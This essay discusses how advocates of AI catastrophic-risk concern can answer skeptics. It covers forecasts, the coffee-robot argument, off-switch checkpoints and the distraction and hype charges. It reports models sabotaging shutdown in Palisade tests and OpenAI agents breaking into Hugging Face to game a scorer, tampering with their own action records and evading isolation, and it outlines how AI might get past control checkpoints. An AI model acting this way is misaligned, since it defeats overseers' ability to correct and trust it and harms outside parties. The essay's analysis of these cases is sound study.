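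Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR also says the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of it to spending and other inputs. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Mother Jones reports that later in November OpenAI released richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure.

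Even if METR is right about Anthropic, AI that speeds up research may not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. More capable AI does more research, this adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if each step is strong enough, and AI's work could add too little to the total effort if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that such a shortage was already a severe limit, but it could still become one later.

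### 2027 or 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, using the institute's demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. A skeptic can fairly cite this against anyone who calls 2027 the expert view, but it is a poor answer to the argument that safety work needs a long lead time. That date is only 24 years away. If there is an even chance that AGI will have arrived by then, and making it safe takes 25 years, anyone who starts today is about as likely to be late as on time.

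Advocates have changed their own forecasts considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now tells Mother Jones that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The "after all" suggests that he had given up on that date for a while. He may be right to change his forecast as evidence comes in, but a skeptic who has watched it change will want to know what would change it again.

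Christiano says there is a "reasonable chance" that AI will cause mass deaths or overthrow a government within six months. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, his supporters can point out that he never called it certain, while critics can accuse him of raising a false alarm. A numerical probability would have let people judge him more fairly, at least if they could compare it with his other forecasts.

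Someone who predicts disaster by a certain date, sees the date pass, and then says that safety takes decades anyway has switched from the first answer to the second. The second may be sound, but the skeptic will reasonably see it as an excuse. The advocate should admit that the forecast was wrong before moving on. Advocates do better to present the two answers separately from the start, as Mowshowitz does. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and calls a plan bad if it assumes we have longer than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

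### Overselling the evidence

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts part of her account of METR's study under the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast". She goes on to say that the figure covers tasks that are easy to measure, that it could be as low as 1.3x, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning about what caused the speedup. Her account is fair, but many people will see only the heading, and a skeptic who then reads METR's caveats may suspect that advocates exaggerate everything.

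Advocates need to be even more careful with companies' figures about themselves. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

An advocate who cites only benchmarks is also easy to answer. A critic told the writer Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, that METR's chart and similar measures implied very short timelines. Hanania replied in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* with Naam's chart of results on real work. The critic's case would have been stronger if he had brought up that chart himself and explained why he expected the trend to continue anyway.

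### If AI does come soon

A skeptic who accepts all the evidence of rapid progress still has little reason to expect a catastrophe. Even if Carlsmith became certain that people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system, his three-premise estimate would rise only from about 4.6% to 7%, because most of his doubt is about the other two premises.

Those premises are about whether such systems would be hard to make safe and whether they could defeat us. The speed of AI progress affects both indirectly. Rodriguez points out that if each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that each new model is safe. LeCun's confidence depends partly on AI improving slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, so evidence of a sudden acceleration should worry him more than it would worry someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own.

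Rapid progress can also help the skeptic. Mother Jones describes leading models as already superhuman at mathematics, and they haven't tried to take over the world. An advocate can reply that skill at mathematics gives a system little power over people, and that some of these models did break into Hugging Face. But someone who said in 2016 that superhuman AI was centuries away, and now admits to being wrong, may be less worried about it than they were then.

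## Answering "it is only a tool and we can switch it off"

A skeptic can expect very capable AI within a few years and still see no danger in it. The skeptic may say that a machine that does chemistry won't want anything, just as a calculator doesn't, and that nobody would program it to protect itself. If it did something we didn't like, the skeptic may add, we would correct it or turn it off. In Field's survey, people who expected AI to be just a tool also tended to think we could switch it off, so advocates will often hear both doubts from the same person.

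The objections "it is only a tool" and "we can switch it off" need different answers. Advocates answer the first with the argument from instrumental convergence, which they use to explain where unwanted goals would come from. To answer the second, they have to show that people might not notice the danger in time, or might notice and keep the system running anyway. Before 2025 they had little except thought experiments to support either answer.

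### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's best-known thought experiment is about a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described drives like this one in 2008, and Bostrom made them central to *Superintelligence*. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) name four of the usual sub-goals: self-preservation, gaining resources, improving cognitive abilities, and preventing changes to the current goal.

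The argument needs four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that make plans and carry them out to reach a goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, such a system will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps its goal and gains resources.
3. A capable system will work this out and act on it without anyone programming it to.
4. It will do so persistently and skillfully enough that people can't correct it.

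Someone who says "AI is just a tool" rejects the first premise. A navigation app finds a route, but nothing in the app depends on whether anyone takes it. Yampolskiy replies that the line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy and will shift as tools gain abilities. In 2021 that was mostly a prediction. Companies now build AI agents, which can take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human intervention (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). A skeptic can still object that an agent that books a flight and then stops has no lasting goals.

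The second premise depends on how risky it is to resist, even though it sounds like a truism. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee because there is a 10% chance that somebody turns it off on the way. If it could disable the switch at no risk, its chance would rise to 100%. But if people would catch it and shut it down in 15% of attempts, its chance would fall to 85%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. So the argument implies that resistance will come mainly from systems that can avoid being caught, and that a weak system's obedience is poor evidence that a strong one will obey.

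A different goal can even make the off switch useful to the robot. Russell proposes leaving machines unsure about what people want. Suppose the robot estimates that its errand has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it disables the switch and carries on, it can expect to do 2 units of good. If it leaves the switch to someone who knows which case it is and stops only a harmful errand, it can expect to do 6. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain it is right, and if it also expects people to make mistakes, it expects to do better without the switch. A skeptic who says "then design it properly" still has a serious point, but companies would have to find a way to do this with the language models they actually train.

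LeCun disputes the third premise. In a Facebook post quoted by Yampolskiy, LeCun says that evolution gave people the drive to control others and their resources, and that there is no reason to build it into AI. He finds the coffee story absurd because the robot's engineers would have to be extremely talented yet "extremely stupid and careless" in leaving out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that research shows these drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons. This responds to the remark about evolution but not to the one about engineers, which is a claim about how careful AI companies are.

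Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the third premise for another reason. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values, such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong. Advocates reply that a system can understand a rule and still not follow it.

Someone who grants all this can still reject the fourth premise. Thorstad doubts that AI systems will seek power on the scale the argument requires, and many other skeptics think people will step in long before any power-seeking matters.

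### Five chances to step in

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues combine this remark with similar ones by other skeptics into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence is possible and could have goals that conflict with ours. Its premises are that such a system could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people can intervene at every one. Its conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe.

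They identify five checkpoints and explain how each might fail:

| Checkpoint | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | Developers may not recognize a dangerous system in advance, and competitors may not agree to stop |
| Handing over the resources it needs | It could make money on financial markets and acquire them itself |
| Automating the whole economy | It could manipulate the economy that already exists |
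| Giving it access to weapons of mass destruction | It could break into military networks |
| Turning it off | It could copy itself elsewhere, or become so embedded in vital systems that turning it off would cause chaos |

They find the first checkpoint the most promising and the other four unconvincing, because they think skeptics who rely on those four underestimate what a superintelligence could do. But this conclusion follows largely from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at planning and persuasion, which would make it good at getting past guards. People will have to deal with weaker systems first, and the checkpoints may work on those.

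One of the four also deserves a better answer. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that AI depends on people for chips and energy much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would try to preserve us until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could trade shares and influence public opinion. That might get it money and allies, but it would still depend on human workers.

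The checkpoints argument is weakest in its conclusion, because it shows that people can intervene, but the skeptic needs to show that they will. Swoboda and colleagues point out that when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

More recent evidence supports the skeptics more. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withheld its latest model because of safety concerns, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the company slowed some of its research after its agents attacked another company. So AI companies do sometimes stop, at least after a scare, though they can start again whenever they like. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes a bipartisan proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that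 would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Skeptics who rely on the off switch have a good reason to support the proposal.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried more about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

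### Models that avoided shutdown

In May 2025 advocates got some experimental results to go with the coffee robot. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models from several companies a series of basic math problems. After the third problem, a warning said that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. In one version of the test, the instructions also told the model to allow itself to be shut down. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, a newsletter, gives the number of runs out of 100 in which some of the models sabotaged the shutdown:

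| Model | Told to allow shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | 79 |
| codex-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | 30 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 |

The results resemble Russell's story, except that the task was solving math problems instead of fetching coffee. Skeptics call such tests contrived, and the numbers partly support them. Adding a single sentence reduced o3's count from 79 runs to 7. This suggests that in most of the 79 runs the model had conflicting cues, a job to finish and a warning that the computer would shut down, and nobody had told it which mattered more.

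That still leaves the seven runs in which o3 had a clear instruction. An off switch that fails 7% of the time is unreliable, although with only 100 runs the true rate could be between about 3% and 14%. The single case from o4-mini is hardly evidence at all. An advocate can add that removing an obstacle to finish a job is what the argument predicts, and that it requires no fear of death.

Clark goes further, writing in a heading that some OpenAI models "really don't want to be shutdown", which makes it sound as though they value their own survival. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models did well on this test.) Researchers could test this by comparing runs in which problems remain with runs in which the model has finished. If the sabotage stops when the work is done, the model was resisting shutdown in order to finish the task.

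### The summer of 2026

According to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), published in July, a single agent attacked Hugging Face because it had become "hyperfocused" on its score and was trying to get the test's answer sheet.

Outside investigators later corrected much of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI used no such check, so the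 agents could have got full marks just by submitting their answers.

Other companies had similar trouble. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured tests. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, puts the total by September at four for Anthropic and one for Meta.

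The Hugging Face case is the best documented, and it bears on several of the doubts above. The agents' instructions clearly limited them to the intended approach. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This casts some doubt on Mitchell's view, though agents far short of superintelligence can't refute a claim about superintelligence. Nobody had told the agents to seek access to other computers or tamper with the records of their own actions, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents developed these harmful sub-goals while pursuing an ordinary goal, a better test score.

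The agents were much less like the coffee robot when it came to self-preservation. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Several volunteered for experiments that ended their runs early, and agents often helped one another when doing so didn't improve their own scores. A robot that cared only about its own coffee wouldn't do any of this. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators had no mandate to examine that.

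The incident also shows that people can notice a problem and step in without stopping it from coming back. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed the sequence. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The company investigated, paused some tests and, on 6 July, replaced the system the agents had used for messages, which erased all their messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, new agents were passing messages again.

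Stopping the agents was fairly easy. Many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. An outside process had probably killed them, though the investigators couldn't tell what triggered it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### "Ordinary security failures"

Many skeptics think the summer's events showed only that AI companies are bad at security. The Korea Times attributes the incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known practices could fix, and says that AI-enabled hackers have used traditional methods, only faster. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait headlines. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents and that journalists panicked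 because they believed the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. He also objects to the word "hacking", but that goes too far, since the agents got into another company's private databases and knew that this was not part of their task.

The word "rogue" may also have legal consequences. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point out that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. If investigators focus on the model's behavior and neglect management's decisions, they risk giving OpenAI a defense. An advocate can accept this without weakening the case for concern about AI, because the model's behavior is still worth knowing about even when the company is responsible for it.

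The most thorough skeptical account is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and called it a tool that "we can and should remain in control of". They argued that keeping control wouldn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expected a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

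Narayanan and Kapoor reconsidered this view in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They distinguish alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from control, which adds safeguards outside it. Many safety researchers saw the summer as a crisis for alignment, while security specialists saw companies skipping basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have a point. In their view, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but controlling more capable agents will require investment in better ones. They would put extra money into control ahead of alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do.

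They also list their mistakes. They had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, as opposed to releasing it, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". The last admission also weakens LeCun's objection to the coffee robot, since he assumed that nobody could be both so talented and so careless.

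But they haven't become advocates. They disagree that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also think the summer's events supported their view that AI failures will be gradual and visible. The public found out about the agents' behavior and reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces".

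Cotra has a good reply to that. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators, and could easily have been sneakier if they had been focused on people. Also, nobody can count the unnoticed failures, so we can't conclude from the ones that came to light that all of them will.

Pinker remained a skeptic after the summer. Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest example of well-known skeptics who changed their views, though the change concerned corporate carelessness and hacking, not extinction.

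### What an advocate can fairly say about Hugging Face

Some advocates treated the incident as the end of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it even more "exactly what has been predicted" than he had thought possible. The Nation announced that time had run out for AI risk deniers. The investigation supports some of the claims that people make about the incident much better than others:

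| Claim | What the investigation supports |
|---|---|
| The agents broke rules they understood | Yes, many said in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope |
| They took harmful steps that no person had asked for | Yes |
| They tried to keep themselves running | No clear sign of it, and some gave up their own runs |
| They wanted lasting power | No, they sought access in order to pass a test |
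| Nobody could stop them | No |
| They would have done something worse if necessary | Unknown, because OpenAI and the investigators left this out of scope |

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyze it. They warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

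Writing in her own name, Cotra went further, saying that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". One reader asked what the mechanism would be, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't just unplugged the internet. Cotra then explained that she expects agents to be able to run secretly inside an AI company within six months, and that a takeover might grow from there. An advocate who quotes her percentage should include this explanation and say that the figure expresses a feeling, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is.

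A skeptic might say that OpenAI was negligent because it gave hacking software a broken test and failed to contain it. The advocate should agree. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be broken into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and better security would have contained them. The advocate can then ask whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted its agents to attack another company.

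A skeptic may object that the system was only trying to get a high score, but this is close to what Omohundro and Russell predicted. Advocates can point this out, and they should also admit that a system that breaks into a company to pass a test is far from one that takes over the world.

If the skeptic adds that the agents stopped when something stopped them, the advocate should concede that too. They may still disagree about whether people would notice a more capable and more secretive group of agents in time, and whether agents like these would go further if a test required it. METR wants outside researchers to investigate such questions after every serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of them, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehavior and whether the company's remedy would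 work. If a few badly designed training runs were to blame and OpenAI could reliably fix them, the incident would be much weaker evidence for the advocate's case.

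## Answering the charge that catastrophe talk distracts or serves the companies

Some skeptics care less about whether AI could kill everyone than about the effects of saying it could. They make three charges, often together. One is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Another is that the real danger comes from people who misuse AI, not from AI itself. Many also suspect that the warnings are hype that helps AI companies sell products or get the laws they want.

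Each charge needs its own answer. Warnings could distract people and enrich companies even if the danger is real, so advocates can't answer either complaint with more evidence of danger. The charge about misuse concerns the danger itself, and an advocate may be able to accept most of it.

### Who says it distracts

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause provoked the best-known version of the distraction charge. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The four had earlier written a well-known paper on the harms of language models. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power in a few hands.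 Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said a year later that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly said before the British government's AI summit in November 2023 that speculation shouldn't crowd out "proximate challenges". He wanted companies and governments to work together on AI's role in the next year's elections (The New Daily, 2023).

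DAIR also said that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is a little unfair. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and risk losing control of civilization, but it presented these as future choices. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* replied that misinformation and the effects on workers are real risks, though not in the way the letter implied.

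### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the charge from a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and several similar articles. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. Its second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises, and this is how they answer the four parts of the first:

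| Claimed effect | Their answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Tech executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves | Executives do this in many industries because they have money and power, and plenty of academics and campaigners warn about extinction too |
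| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies react quickly to present failures that hurt their brands |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They respond to the second premise that attention and money aren't always zero-sum, and that someone who worries about extinction may look at many ways AI could go wrong, including some that are already happening. They accept that talk of catastrophe could distract people somewhat, but conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

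One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter DAIR was attacking. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but parts of it are weak. The California veto shows that a bill on catastrophic risk failed, but the bill still took up attention, since legislators had to debate and pass it before the governor could veto it. Their example of a company reacting to present harm is Google, which took its image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Those pictures embarrassed Google in front of customers, so the example is little evidence of how companies react to harms that customers never see, such as the trauma of the workers who filter AI systems' outputs.

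Their reconstruction also leaves out one of DAIR's main complaints. In its statement, DAIR objects that describing AI as a powerful mind leads people to blame the machine, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". In 2026, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues made much the same point about the word "rogue". Advocates can answer this complaint by naming the company and saying what it did. For example, "OpenAI gave its agents a broken test and failed to contain them" is as alarming as "AI went rogue" and more accurate.

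### What five headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

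Three of the four groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were in the next ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened.

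The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction charge predicts that they would also make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Ratings of those harms changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
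| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Of these numbers, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 falls just short of that standard. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and it makes some sense, because losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But the fall didn't recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

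In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or jobs. It can't show the effect of years of such headlines, and everyone in the control group had presumably seen some already.

### A survey is not a budget

Participants could rate every risk highly because they didn't have to choose between them, but a legislator with one free afternoon or an editor with one front page does. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI's present harms. Fear of extinction might lead it to add $5 million for safety research, leaving the existing work fully funded, or to take the $5 million from that work, cutting its budget in half. The foundation's staff might be just as worried about bias in both cases.

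The evidence on money and press attention is much thinner than the survey evidence. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown as existential risk became prominent, and that AI ethics organizations kept receiving money. But interest in AI overall rose sharply after ChatGPT, so a topic that held steady may have lost some of its share of attention. The figures also can't show how much money the ethics organizations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

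Governments provide examples for both sides. According to ITPro Today, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, focused on doomsday scenarios before his 2023 summit. That same week the White House issued an order on more tangible problems, including bias and lost jobs. So fear of catastrophe may have shaped one government's agenda, but it didn't stop another from acting on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. That warning doesn't show that policymakers had been distracted, and a committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

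Catastrophe talk may also hold the attention of a few ministers and donors but not of the public, in which case surveys of the public could miss the distraction it causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

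An advocate can fairly say that nobody has shown a large diversion of money or attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, citing the experiments and saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

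### "The real danger is people"

Computer scientist Noel Sharkey blames many of AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others worry about terrorists, or about careless officials who give a flawed system too much to do. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors imagine a government that lets AI launch nuclear weapons. They point out that a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to cause that disaster than a superintelligence.

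Swoboda and colleagues turned this line of thought into the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here means ordinary human limits, including ignorance, recklessness and malice, and it covers whole organizations as well as individuals. The argument has four premises and an intermediate step:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
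3. So we can reduce the risk that way.
4. We have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If we can reduce the risk that way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need for such spending.

Swoboda and colleagues think premise 5 is the weakest, because we can work on more than one problem at once. We may also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which vulnerabilities matter. The events of summer 2026 give this view some support, since Narayanan and Kapoor admitted afterwards that they had neglected the risks of testing AI.

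They also doubt premise 1. Several researchers might each act reasonably and produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to check the combination was a human frailty. But if every disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that we may get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that people may be too frail to overcome their frailties in time. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth about regulation but doesn't justify ignoring takeover scenarios.

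This is fair, but they give the important truth too little credit. A government wouldn't need any theory of superintelligence to require the basic precautions that OpenAI skipped before the Hugging Face attack.

Many people who point to misuse have already accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed an AI system built to design medicines, using it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some perhaps deadlier than any known. An advocate who hears "the real danger is terrorists" can agree that this danger is serious, and may even think it more likely than a takeover. Even if the chance of a disaster from misuse were 10%, there could still be a 5% chance of a takeover.

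But AI takeover and misuse by people sometimes need different remedies. An AI that does exactly what its user wants would address many worries about takeover, and it would also be what a terrorist wants. Better security against the theft of AI models helps with both dangers.

### Hype in two directions

The Wire Science asks why the people who build AI and profit from it lead the warnings, or, in its words, why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One reason it offers is that a company sacrifices much less by talking about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm it already does. *Nature*'s editorial claims that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

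Andrew Ng, by contrast, suspected that companies frighten governments into passing laws that hold back their rivals, which economists call regulatory capture. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, quotes him as saying that many large companies would find it convenient "not to have to compete with open-sourced large language models", which anyone can download and adapt.

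*Nature* argues that fear helps companies avoid regulation, while Ng argues that it helps them get it. They could both be right about different companies, or about one that wants light rules for itself and heavy ones for its competitors. But if a critic switches between the two explanations to suit each case, nothing a company does could count against the theory. An advocate should ask which law the critic has in mind and who would gain from it.

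Companies can also gain by playing the danger down. In July 2023, just after Meta released its own model for others to use freely, Clegg called language models "quite stupid", according to Fortune (2023). Later that year he compared fear of AI to the "moral panic" over video games and bicycles, and warned against regulating too early. A law against open models would have hurt Meta, so his reassurance served the company at least as much as alarm served its rivals.

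Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives usually minimized the risks of their products, and take this as a reason to doubt that AI executives gain by exaggerating theirs. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a software company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power, while a tobacco company has nothing to gain by calling its cigarettes unusually deadly.

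Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, especially when the actions cost them money. Sam Altman's announcement in July 2026 that we are now in "the singularity" cost OpenAI nothing and advertised its products. When OpenAI later withheld its latest model over safety concerns, it presumably gave up revenue, which is harder to explain as hype. A cynic can reply that withholding a model also advertises its abilities to investors, and that the company can always release it later.

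The summer's security failures are even harder to see as marketing. Anthropic blamed its own on misconfigured tests, which doesn't make the company look good, and the Hugging Face attack led to federal and state investigations. Higgins's complaint about hype may still be right, because a company can lose control of its agents and also exaggerate what they can do.

Support for binding rules that could cost companies a lot, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, would be a better test of whether they believe their own warnings. If a company warns of extinction but fights every such rule, critics should discount its warnings.

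### What a motive can show

A bad motive doesn't make an argument unsound. A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people fear fire, but anyone can check whether the wiring in a house is faulty. Similarly, someone who doubts Carlsmith's premises has to examine them, no matter who repeats them or why.

Motives matter when people can't check a claim and have to take someone's word for it. Suppose a skeptic gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company, which knows more, says that it is. If the company would say so in 80% of cases where a model is dangerous and 20% of cases where it isn't, the skeptic should now believe:

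P(dangerous, given the warning) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

If the company would issue the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because warnings help sales, a reader who put the chance of danger at 10% before the warning should still put it at 10% afterward. The warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. The same is true of reassurance from a company that would offer it whatever it knew.

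*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) makes a similar distinction in its reply to *Nature*. Price thinks institutions that manage risk should filter out attacks on the motives of people who raise the alarm, unless those attacks bear on whether their advice is credible.

Advocates can therefore strengthen their case by relying less on executives. Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. That doesn't prove him right, but it makes his warning hard to dismiss as promotion for Google. Investigations by outsiders are even better because they give skeptics something to examine. With the METR and Redwood Research report on Hugging Face, readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's word for most of what happened.

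AI companies have hidden risks as well as publicized them. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety problems. If they were right, such agreements fit poorly with the idea that the company wants everyone to be afraid, and they are also a reason to trust it less.

### Where priorities meet and where they conflict

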